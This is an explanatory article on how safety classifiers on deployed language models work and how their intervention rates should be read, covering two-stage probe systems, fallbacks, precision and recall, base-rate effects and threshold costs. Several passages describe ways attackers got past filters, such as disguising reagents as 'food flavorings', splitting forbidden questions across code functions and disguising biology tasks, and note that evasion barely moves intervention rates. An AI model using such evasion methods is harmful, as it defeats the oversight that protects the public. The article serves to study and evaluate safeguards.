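# Safety classifiers in deployed language models: how intervention rates are measured and what a drop shows

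## What safety filters do and what counts as an intervention

A safety classifier, or safety filter, automatically checks whether a request to a large language model, or the model's answer, falls in a category that the developer restricts. Most restricted categories are ones where a very capable model could help someone do great damage, such as biological weapons and attacks on computer systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run such filters on live use of their Claude, GPT and Gemini models. When a filter flags a request or an answer, the developer's software may respond with an intervention, which can be stopping the answer, handing the request to a weaker model, or altering the answer.

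Developers publish figures on how often their filters intervene and tend to present a fall as good news. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related interventions on Claude Fable 5, released in June, by about 85%. Such a fall could come from a more accurate filter, a more permissive one, or a change in what people ask. To tell these apart, readers first need to know what the filter does and what the developer counted.

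### Trained refusals and filters

Developers also train language models to decline some requests themselves. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes both layers for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials. Separately, automated monitors look for suspicious activity and route high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyberattacks. The second layer is there because, according to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, current training methods do not make refusals robust enough against people who try to defeat them.

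Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 allows a rough comparison of the effects of training and filters, because Anthropic also released the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the filters removed. On a standard set of harmful prompts covering 16 policy areas and seven languages, Mythos 5 gave a harmless response 97.09% of the time with no filters running. Fable 5, with its filters on, scored 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error, so the harmless responses came almost entirely from training. On a benchmark of 41 browser-engine vulnerabilities, however, Mythos 5 without filters built complete exploits for more than half of them, while Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The filters therefore matter most in a few technical fields where the model would otherwise give help that is dangerous if misused.

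A filter's block and the model's own refusal are easy to confuse in a log. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for software developers (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), notes that both return the same label, "refusal". An additional field names the filter that fired. Anyone who counts the label alone will therefore include the model's own refusals in the total for filter interventions.

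### What a filter reads

Filters differ in which part of a conversation they examine. An input classifier reads the request before the model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this family, which used one of each, both trained on examples generated from a set of written rules.

That arrangement is weak because each classifier sees only half of the exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got the model to write "food flavorings" wherever it meant a chemical reagent, so the answer looked harmless to an output classifier that couldn't read the request. Other attackers split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it, so the input looked like ordinary code. Anthropic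 responded with an exchange classifier, which first scores the request alone, then scores the growing answer together with the request after each batch of words. In tests it resisted attacks better than the older pair of classifiers, but it needed about 50% more computing power.

On Fable models, the input that filters check includes files, stored memory, web search results and material from connected services as well as what the user typed, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A request to summarize a web page can therefore trigger a filter because of text on the page that the user hasn't read.

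### One request through a two-stage system

Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of compute, so developers now run a lighter check first. For example, when a pharmacology student asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 how the antidotes to nerve agents work, the question goes through the lighter check first in the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for that model.

As the model reads a question and writes an answer, it turns each word or piece of a word into long lists of numbers, called its internal activations. The first stage of the filter is a linear probe, which multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Anthropic set the weights by training the probe on harmful and harmless exchanges, so a high total means that the activations resemble those from harmful exchanges. The probe produces a score at every step, and a running average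 smooths the scores so that a single odd word does not trigger it. The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs roughly 377,000 operations per word-piece, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

Suppose the words "nerve agent" push the student's score over the probe's threshold. The system now sends the exchange to the second stage, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained as a classifier. This classifier produces a score of its own, and the system combines the two:

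final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In an invented example, the probe score is 2 and the system intervenes when the final score is above 0. If the classifier recognises a textbook question and returns −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and the answer continues without the student knowing it was checked. If the student instead asks how to make the agent and the classifier returns 3, the final score is 1.1 + 1.35 = 2.45, and the system intervenes.

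Most escalations end without a refusal, as the student's did. In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on real Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which means that it scored exchanges without acting on the scores. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole marked 0.05% for refusal. Out of 10,000 exchanges, about 550 went to the second stage and 5 would have ended in an intervention. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the escalation to calling a manager. The comparison is fair, because the first stage can be oversensitive without its false alarms reaching the user. Someone who mistook early flags for interventions would overstate the intervention rate about a hundredfold. The paper makes this mistake easier by using "flag rate" for the share of queries refused.

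Fable 5's cybersecurity filters follow the same two-stage plan. Other designs treat an early flag differently. For Gemini, Kramár and colleagues tested a probe with two thresholds. A request that scores below the lower one passes, a request that scores above the upper one counts as an attack without further review, and a larger model decides only the uncertain cases in between, which can be fewer than 10% of the total. The first tier of OpenAI's biology filter, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, checks only whether a request is about biology, so it presumably flags many harmless requests, such as homework questions.

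### What happens when a filter fires

The bluntest action is a block, which gives the user no answer or cuts one off partway. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when developers use Claude through its programming interface, a block arrives as a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The developer decides what the product's users see. OpenAI's own users may see messages such as "This content can't be shown".

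A fallback sends the request to a less capable model instead of blocking it. In the Claude apps, the user of a Fable model sees a notice that the model has switched and an answer labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If the user has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses. Requests that try to extract the model's private reasoning are blocked, with no fallback. The API doesn't fall back by default either, so the same filter decision can be a fallback in the app and a block in a program. The action also varies by model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a dual-use virology question (one with both legitimate and harmful uses) switches Claude Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, while Opus 5 itself has no biology fallback.

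OpenAI has a milder variant that is hard to classify. Some users see a message that their request needs additional safety checks, which take time, and that they can retry on a faster and possibly less capable model. If the user accepts, this is effectively a fallback, but a count of automatic fallbacks would miss it.

With a hidden change, the user sees nothing unusual. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original system card for Fable 5, which disclosed such a measure against people using the model to build competing frontier models. Fable 5 would still answer their requests, but less well. The methods included rewriting the prompt and steering, which shifts the model's behaviour by altering its internal activations. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected loudly, and Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks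 back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported a day after the launch that the company had apologised and would make the safeguard visible. It is now an ordinary fallback. Outsiders cannot count hidden changes directly, so they have only the developer's own figure.

Developers can also act later, on the account, so the user notices nothing at the time of the original request. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests that look innocent individually. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says that it may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break its rules. OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to certain models once suspicious activity passes a set level, after which requests return an error. An account review can increase the number of interventions a user meets later,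 but it is not itself an intervention like a block, a fallback or a hidden change, because the answer has already gone out.

### Four outcomes

Whether the filter was right depends on the policy it enforces. A request is in scope if the written policy covers it, whether or not the person making it would do any harm. Each filter decision has one of four outcomes. The table uses invented numbers for a filter that has handled 100,000 requests.

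| | Filter intervenes | Filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **In scope** | Caught harm: 90 | Missed harm (false negative): 10 |
| **Out of scope** | False positive: 999 | Correct pass: 98,901 |

The usual measures are all ratios of these cells:

- The base rate is the share of all requests that are in scope: 100 of 100,000, or 0.1%.
- Recall is the share of in-scope requests that the filter catches: 90 of 100, or 90%.
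- The false positive rate is the share of out-of-scope requests on which it intervenes: 999 of 99,900, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of interventions that were on in-scope requests: 90 of 1,089, or about 8%.

The last two figures count the same mistakes against different totals. The filter intervenes on only one in a hundred harmless requests, yet eleven of every twelve interventions are on harmless requests because there are so many more of them. The intervention rate is the share of all requests that trigger the filter, here 1,089 of 100,000, or about 1.1%. Even careful sources switch between these measures. Cunningham and colleagues give their 0.05% as the share of all production queries refused, while Anthropic's plain-language account of the same work calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two numbers will be close when almost all traffic is harmless, but a refusal rate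 on harmless queries measures errors, so someone has to have established which queries were harmless.

The "caught harm" cell includes requests made for good purposes. If a vaccine researcher asks Fable 5 about modifying a virus, the fallback counts as a success for the filter, because the policy covers dual-use virology whatever the researcher's purpose. Anthropic has also added a safety margin around the in-scope material, where the filter blocks requests that are very probably benign. Anthropic calls these blocks false positives, although it chose to accept them. Other false positives are accidental. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns that git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program, can set off a filter against chemical and biological weapons because they look like the ciphers that attackers use.

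A user can still get an answer after a false positive. For example, a filter may wrongly flag a question about a blood test, which then falls back to Opus and gets answered. A false refusal occurs when a harmless request goes unanswered, and the model's own training can cause one even when no filter is involved.

### Units of counting

An intervention rate also needs a denominator. If a filter blocks one message in a single ten-message session, the rate is 10% of messages but 100% of sessions. On Fable 5's exploit-writing test, the filters flagged 99% of attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. If each flagged attempt had stopped at its first flag, the filters would have flagged under 4% of turns.

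Fallbacks also require a choice between counting interventions and counting the answers they affect. After a conversation on the API has fallen back, Anthropic can send later messages straight to the weaker model for about an hour without recording a new refusal. If the filter fires on the third of ten messages and this routing lasts for the rest of the conversation, there has been one intervention, but the weaker model has written eight of the ten answers. Retries can instead inflate the count of blocked messages. The text that caused the block is still in the conversation, so a user who resends the same message will probably be blocked again, and three attempts at one question count as three blocked messages in a single session. Bricken and colleagues note that when several copies of a model work on a task together, only the copy that hit the filter falls back. The session still counts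 as one with an intervention.

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, and it reported how much the hidden change affected as a share of traffic. Comparing the two figures requires knowing how long the sessions were and how the interventions clustered within them.

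## What an intervention rate can reveal in principle

For a given unit of counting, such as sessions, the intervention rate depends on the base rate of harmful use and on the classifier's recall and false positive rate. Developers often publish only the intervention rate. How much a reader can infer from it depends mostly on how rare harmful use is.

### One equation with three unknowns

The filter stops in-scope sessions at a rate equal to its recall, and out-of-scope sessions at its false positive rate. Weighting each rate by that group's share of traffic and adding the two gives

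intervention rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

Epidemiologists use the same equation for medical tests. In *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, infected people take the place of in-scope sessions and positive results take the place of interventions. With r for the intervention rate, b for the base rate, s for the recall and f for the false positive rate, the equation rearranges to

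r = f + b × (s − f)

When harmful use is rare, the intervention rate is very close to the false positive rate. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, b is 0.01%, so the last term adds at most about 0.01 percentage points. A filter with a 1% false positive rate will then have an intervention rate of 1.0099% if it catches every harmful session and 0.9999% if it catches none.

An intervention rate is even harder to interpret when the base rate of harmful sessions is unknown, because one number cannot determine the base rate, the share of harmful sessions the filter catches, and the share of harmless sessions it stops. Suppose a filter intervenes in 10,000 out of a million sessions. It might be catching 95 of 100 harmful sessions and stopping 9,905 harmless ones. It might be catching all of 10,000 harmful sessions and stopping no harmless ones. Or it might be catching 5,000 of 50,000 harmful sessions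 and stopping 5,000 harmless ones.

If a filter intervenes in 0.05% of sessions, its false positives can affect at most 0.05% of sessions, which is solid evidence that it rarely gets in the way of ordinary users. It also can't catch harm in more than 0.05% of sessions, but the rate doesn't limit how much harm it misses.

### A million sessions before and after an update

In a hypothetical example, a developer handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and the policy covers exactly those 100. The filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It stops 95 harmful sessions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so it intervenes 10,094 times.

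The developer then updates the filter, and the false positive rate drops to 0.4%. The filter now stops about 4,000 harmless sessions. The table shows two versions of the update, one in which recall stays at 95% and one in which it drops to 50%.

| | Before | After, recall 95% | After, recall 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions caught | 95 | 95 | 50 |
| Harmful sessions missed | 5 | 5 | 50 |
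| False positives | 9,999 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Total interventions | 10,094 | 4,095 | 4,050 |
| Fall in interventions | | 59.4% | 59.9% |
| Precision | 0.94% | 2.32% | 1.23% |

An announcement of "about 60% fewer interventions" would be true of both updates, although the second lets through ten times as many harmful sessions as before. The totals differ by only 45, and chance alone would move a count of about 4,000 by roughly its square root, 63, in either direction, so even someone with the exact totals couldn't tell the two updates apart. If the new filter caught no harmful sessions, the fall would be 60.4%.

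The problem doesn't show up in precision either. Precision rises in both cases, because the update removes thousands of false positives and at most a few dozen catches. A developer could truthfully report fewer interventions and better precision after an update that halved the filter's ability to catch harm. The share of uninterrupted sessions that are harmless is even less useful, at 99.9995% after the first update and 99.995% after the second.

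### The base-rate argument

Alarms meant to detect computer break-ins have the same problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. A detector that flags all 20 needs a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it flags only 70% of the intruders' records at the same false positive rate, the share of real alarms drops to 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to one in 1,000, the share drops to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit how useful such a system can be.

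Axelsson worried that a security officer would learn to ignore the alarm. A safety filter on a language model acts without anyone having to trust it, so low precision harms users instead. A precision of 1% may be tolerable if the intervention is a switch to a slightly weaker model, but it would be very hard to defend if each intervention closed an account. More importantly for reading developers' reports, the calculation shows that a large change in recall barely changes precision, so a precision figure contains very little information about recall.

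Laboratory tests can hide how much a detector's precision falls when harmful content is rare, because test sets usually include many harmful examples. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested language models as detectors of covert manipulation in chatbot answers, using a set in which half the answers were manipulative. For one type of manipulation, GPT-4.1 had a recall of 99% and a precision of 82%, which imply a false positive rate of about 22%. If only 5% of answers were manipulative, the same error rates would give a precision of about 19%.

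### Why a rate can fall

Each of the causes below can reduce the number of interventions. All the examples are invented.

| Cause | Example | Measurement that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Better discrimination | A retrained filter stops flagging homework about viruses and catches the same harmful requests | Old and new filters run on the same labelled sessions: fewer false positives, same recall |
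| Higher threshold | The developer raises the score needed for an intervention from 0 to 1 | Recall and false positive rate of the unchanged filter at both thresholds |
| Narrower policy | Searching for software bugs becomes an allowed use | One fixed set of sessions labelled under both the old and the new policy |
| Different users or requests | The university term ends and biology students log off | The same filter version run on traffic from both periods, split by type of user and request |
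| Users who rephrase or leave | A nurse who has been blocked twice stops asking about overdoses | What accounts do after their first intervention: reword, give up or cancel |
| Attackers who evade | A group splits a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts | Attack tests with current methods, and human review of sessions the filter passed |
| A model that refuses first | A new model declines requests itself, so its answers contain nothing for the filter to flag | Refusals by the model, counted separately from interventions |
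| New unit or denominator | The developer switches from counting sessions to counting messages | Both periods recalculated in both units |

Better discrimination and a higher threshold are easy to confuse because both reduce false positives. But a higher threshold also lets through harmful requests that score just above the old one. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that OpenAI has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall when detecting users in distress. A filter that discriminates better can improve either recall or the false positive rate without worsening the other. Distinguishing better discrimination from a higher threshold therefore requires a comparison on labelled sessions, with recall reported beside the false positive rate.

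Narrowing a policy changes what recall and the false positive rate measure. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of a fall of around 60% in cybersecurity interventions to a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. After such a decision, stopping a search for vulnerabilities counts as a false positive instead of a correct intervention. Recall can therefore stay at 95% under the new definition while the model gives help that it used to withhold. The classifier's error rates don't measure whether that help is dangerous, which depends on what the developer chose to allow.

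Evasion is the most worrying cause on the list, but when harmful use is rare, it barely changes the intervention rate. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous biology tasks look like ordinary research. In the million-session example, suppose that every attacker learned to do this and the original filter caught none of them. Interventions would fall from 10,094 to 9,999, which is less than 1%. They would fall by the same amount if every attacker gave up. So when harmful use is this rare, a 60% fall must come almost entirely from harmless sessions, either because the filter treats them differently or because users send different ones. The fall is evidence about ordinary users' experience, but it doesn't show whether attackers are doing better, worse or the same.

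A fall in the intervention rate isn't an improvement, even for ordinary users, if it happens because users rephrase their requests or leave. A nurse who no longer asks about overdoses adds no more false positives to the count, but she also no longer gets help. A developer that looked only at totals couldn't distinguish this fall from one caused by fixing the filter.

The unit being counted can matter as much as any of these. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. If a report switched from counting users to counting messages, the rate would appear to fall by 80% even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

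Several causes usually act on the intervention rate at once, but the developer can control for some of them. If the developer runs the old filter in shadow mode beside the new one, both screen the same answers to the same users and attackers, so only the filter or its policy can explain a difference. Reviewers can then read the sessions that the old filter would have stopped and the new one lets through. In the bad version of the update, if the new filter flags nothing that the old one passed, there are about 6,044 such sessions, 45 of them harmful. Reviewers who read a few hundred would probably find two or three harmful ones. In the good version they would find none. This comparison measures the loss of recall but not recall itself, because it does not reveal attacks that both filters miss.

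Social media companies have more experience with such independent measurements. Meta's *Prevalence* describes how the company draws random samples of what people see on Facebook and Instagram and has reviewers label them, whether or not its automated systems flagged them. In early 2025 Meta cut back its proactive enforcement of all but its most serious policies. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that removals of hateful posts on Facebook fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018. Over the same period, the sampled share of views that showed violent content rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09%. The two figures concern different kinds of content, so they don't prove that fewer removals caused more exposure. But the fall in removals alone would have been just as consistent with people posting less hateful content. For its rarest violations,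 Meta can give only an upper limit on prevalence, and requests for help with biological weapons are probably rarer still.

### Correcting for an imperfect test

Epidemiologists have long had to estimate how common a disease is from tests that make mistakes. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, called the frequency of positive results "a bad estimate" of prevalence and gave an adjustment. It is the equation above, solved for the base rate:

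estimated base rate = (r − f) / (s − f)

The numerator removes the positives that would occur even if nobody had the disease. Dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder to account for cases the test misses. If recall and the false positive rate are equal, the denominator is zero and the formula fails, as it should, because a test that is equally likely to flag sick and healthy people can't distinguish them.

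The correction has recently become popular for language-model judges, which grade the answers of other models and make the same two kinds of mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in the notation used here, the raw rate is too high whenever the base rate is below f / (f + 1 − s). For a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, that threshold is one in six. Harmful use of a public chatbot is surely far below that, so an intervention rate read as an estimate of harmful use will be too high, by a factor of about a hundred in the million-session example.

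The formula gives the correct number in that example if its inputs are exact. The intervention rate is 1.0094%, so the estimate is (0.010094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.0001, or 100 harmful sessions in a million. But the developer has to measure the false positive rate. Suppose it does this on 10,000 sessions known to be harmless. It should find about 100 false positives, give or take 10. If it finds 90, it will estimate the false positive rate as 0.9%, and the formula will give 1,163 harmful sessions in a million. If it finds 110, the formula will give −965.

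The trouble comes from subtracting two nearly equal numbers. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the estimate, which in the same notation is

variance = [ r(1 − r)/n + b² × s(1 − s)/m + (1 − b)² × f(1 − f)/k ] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of sessions in live traffic, m is the number of labelled in-scope cases used to measure recall, and k is the number of labelled out-of-scope cases used to measure the false positive rate. At a low base rate, b² is almost zero, so errors in recall hardly matter, but errors in the false positive rate keep nearly their full weight. To reduce their contribution to the uncertainty to 50 sessions either way in the example, the developer would need about 4.5 million labelled harmless sessions, several times the traffic it was trying to measure. Even if both error rates were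 known exactly, chance variation in the number of false positives would leave an uncertainty of about 106 sessions around a true figure of 100.

Edwards and colleagues work through a real, much less extreme case. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid test for HIV. An earlier study of the test had found a recall of 94.1% and one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four fifths of the variance comes from the group of 32. The corrected figure would have been 5.7% if none of them had tested positive and about minus 1% if two had.

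Researchers who apply the correction to language models get the same impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended products existed in a shop's catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's accuracy on invented items was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets an estimate to zero if the observed rate is lower than the judge's false positive rate of 3.2%. This convention is sensible, but a reader could easily mistake the zero for a finding that there were no cases.

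If the filter never fires, the correction cannot produce a useful estimate. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated quality check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. The notes did not affect the verdict, because the developers had made it depend only on crashes and a few hard rules. The zero resulted from this design, so no formula could have turned it into an estimate of the defects.

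Corrected figures can also mislead in before-and-after comparisons if an analyst measures the error rates once and uses them for both periods or both models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on two models answering exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's recall minus its false positive rate was 0.38 for the first model's answers and 0.09 for the second's. When error rates differ this much, using one set for both models can reverse the result, and in Fiedler's study it produced a confident finding that the better model was worse. The same problem could arise when a developer keeps an old model's filter for a new model, since the new model may phrase its answers differently.

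A developer that can read its own flagged sessions has a better method. Reviewers label a random sample of interventions to estimate the precision, which is then multiplied by the number of interventions to estimate how many harmful sessions were caught. This avoids subtracting large numbers. In the example, a sample of 1,000 interventions would contain about nine harmful sessions, give or take three. Scaled up, that is roughly 95 harmful sessions caught, give or take 31. Dividing by a recall of 95% gives an estimate of 100 harmful sessions, with an uncertainty of about a third instead of several times the true figure. However, the recall has to be measured separately. If it comes from a test set and real attacks are harder to detect than those in the set, the estimate will be too low.

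### When the rate does carry information about harm

The intervention rate becomes more informative as harmful use becomes more common. With 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, catches outnumber false positives once slightly more than 1% of sessions are harmful. In 10,000 sessions from accounts already under investigation, 2,000 of them harmful, the filter would catch 1,900 harmful sessions and stop 80 harmless ones, for a total of 1,980 interventions. If recall fell to 50%, the total would drop by 45% to 1,080, which would be easy to notice.

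Removals on social media are closer to this case. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* says that more than 90% of removals on Facebook were correct, so a count of removals there consists mostly of real violations.

For language models, a high base rate can mislead in a different way. If the policy covers all professional virology, many sessions may be in scope, and the intervention rate will follow the number of virologists who use the model. Precision would be high and the rate would respond to changes in recall, but the rate would contain almost no information about the few people who want to cause an outbreak.

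Sudden changes in the number of interventions can be informative even when harmful use is rare, provided the filter and the policy stay the same. The statisticians' correction needs the same condition. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of disease surveillance, relies on the correction only while the test's accuracy is constant. Suppose the filter in the million-session example handles a million sessions every day, and one day an attack campaign adds 1,000 harmful sessions. The filter catches 950 of them, and interventions rise from 10,094 to about 11,044. Ordinary chance variation is about 100 a day, so the increase is easy to detect. A campaign of 100 sessions would add only 95 interventions, too few to distinguish from chance variation.

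A jump still needs an explanation, and Meta has published examples of two very different ones. *Content actioned* describes a hypothetical attack in which spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. Removals rise sharply because the attack is large and easy to detect, then fall afterwards even if detection is improving. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* discloses that a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025. For a language model, news of a disease outbreak could similarly raise the intervention rate by prompting many innocent questions about viruses. The filter's false positive rate is an average over all the harmless questions people ask, so it can change even when the filter stays the same.

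Reading a sample of the extra flagged sessions would usually show which of these had happened. But an attack adds to the count only if the filter recognises it. If the campaign's attackers had a jailbreak that got past the filter, their 1,000 sessions would add nothing to the day's interventions.

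## How the boundary of a filter is set

A developer sets a filter's boundary by writing a policy and choosing a score threshold. Most of the work between those two steps is making training examples, because this kind of filter learns the policy from them.

### From written rules to a working filter

Anthropic starts with what it calls a constitution, a set of plain-language rules listing restricted and permitted kinds of content. In the chemical-weapons version that *Constitutional Classifiers* describes, the restricted list includes acquiring and purifying certain chemicals and scaling up their production. The permitted list includes common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The researchers considered the permitted list essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

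A language model without harmlessness training then writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. Another model uses descriptions of jailbreaks to generate new attacks, some of which span several turns. The researchers also add harmless requests from outside contractors so that the filter's training data includes plenty of ordinary use.

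The mix of examples reflects the kind of misuse the developer fears most. For the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it expects widespread abuse to take that form.

Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the filter must score an answer while the model is still writing it. Two exchanges can share a harmless opening before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score towards 50% throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues focused their probe's training on the points where it gave the highest scores for harm. The probe can then score the opening as harmless and raise its score when harmful material appears.

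The developer chooses the threshold last, on data that the filter did not see in training. For the 2025 system, Anthropic tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives:

- at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations;
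- at most 5% false positives on single-turn requests from WildChat;
- at most 5 percentage points of extra refusals on OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse too much.

On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, the resulting system refused 0.38 percentage points more than the model did without filters.

A filter's refusal rate in live use can differ from the rate set on test data. Cunningham and colleagues set both the older pair of classifiers and the newer exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, the refusal rate was 0.073% for the pair and about half that, 0.038%, for the exchange classifier.

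### The August 2026 biology rewrite

Fable 5 launched in June with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic chose such a broad filter because it judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

The August update, which led to the 85% fall, repeated the whole process. Anthropic rewrote the constitution over several weeks and described benign uses in detail so that the filter would let them through. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Finally, it checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research. The announcement gives no recall figure for that check, so readers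 cannot tell how often the new version misses such requests.

After the update, Fable 5 could interpret lab results, explain symptoms and help clinicians with more of their work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little. Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Retraining can also make a filter stricter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities that its filters should have kept it from finding. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

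### What a false block and a miss cost

How strict a filter should be depends on what its mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, B the cost of blocking a harmless request and M the cost of missing a harmful one. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Intervening then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B, and letting the request through has an expected cost of p × M. Intervening is cheaper when

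p × M > (1 − p) × B

which rearranges to

p > B / (B + M)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the filter should block any request whose probability of being harmful is at least 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. About 999 in 1,000 requests just above that threshold are harmless, and the developer is still right to block them all. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

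The rule also justifies intervening on more requests when the developer can use a fallback instead of a refusal. Suppose refusing a harmless user does 1 unit of harm, a fallback to a weaker model does 0.1 because the user still gets a decent answer, and a miss does 1,000. The threshold for a refusal is about 0.1%, but the threshold for a fallback is 0.1/1,000.1, or about 0.01%. If a request has a 0.05% chance of being harmful, letting it through does 0.5 units of expected harm, compared with about 1 for a refusal and about 0.1 for a fallback. The developer should therefore use a fallback if a weaker model is available, and otherwise let the request through.

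This calculation assumes that the weaker model gives an attacker no help. Elkan stresses that all losses must be measured from the same baseline, so the calculation should count only the harm that the fallback prevents. If an attacker could still do a fifth of the harm with the weaker model, the fallback prevents 800 units instead of 1,000, and the threshold rises from 0.01% to 0.0125%. The correction becomes large only when the weaker model is nearly as dangerous as the stronger one. A developer that replaces refusals with fallbacks may therefore have good reason to intervene more often, and its users may still be better off.

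The ratio of 1,000 is invented, because nobody can reliably estimate the harm of a small contribution to a biological attack. A ratio of 100 would give a threshold of about 1%, and a ratio of 100,000 would give 0.001%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) points out that people often evaluate classifiers as if the right threshold were fixed and known, even in fields such as healthcare where it is uncertain. When the right threshold is uncertain, a comparison of two filters should cover a range of thresholds.

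The probability in the rule also has to be right for live traffic, where harmful requests are much rarer than in a training set. Elkan derived a correction for this. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

live odds = training odds × (live base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

Suppose half of the training examples were harmful, but only one live request in 10,000 is. A classifier score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in training. In live use, the same score means odds of 9 × 1/9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%, which is just below the 0.1% threshold. This correction assumes that harmful requests look the same in live use as in training and differ only in how common they are, which is no longer true when attackers devise new disguises.

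### Moving along the trade-off curve and improving it

At each threshold, a filter has one recall and one false positive rate. Plotting these pairs for every possible threshold produces a curve that shows the available trade-offs between the two. Changing the threshold only moves the filter along this curve, so achieving higher recall at the same false positive rate requires a better classifier.

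In the earlier example of a million sessions, 100 of them harmful, the filter had a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose a higher threshold lowered the false positive rate to 0.4% and recall to 80%. The filter would stop about 6,000 fewer harmless sessions and miss 15 more harmful ones. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false block, the 15 extra misses are as bad as 15,000 false blocks, which outweighs the 6,000 avoided.

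The same reasoning gives a general test. With b for the base rate, a lower threshold is worth having as long as

gain in recall / rise in false positive rate > ((1 − b) / b) × (B / M)

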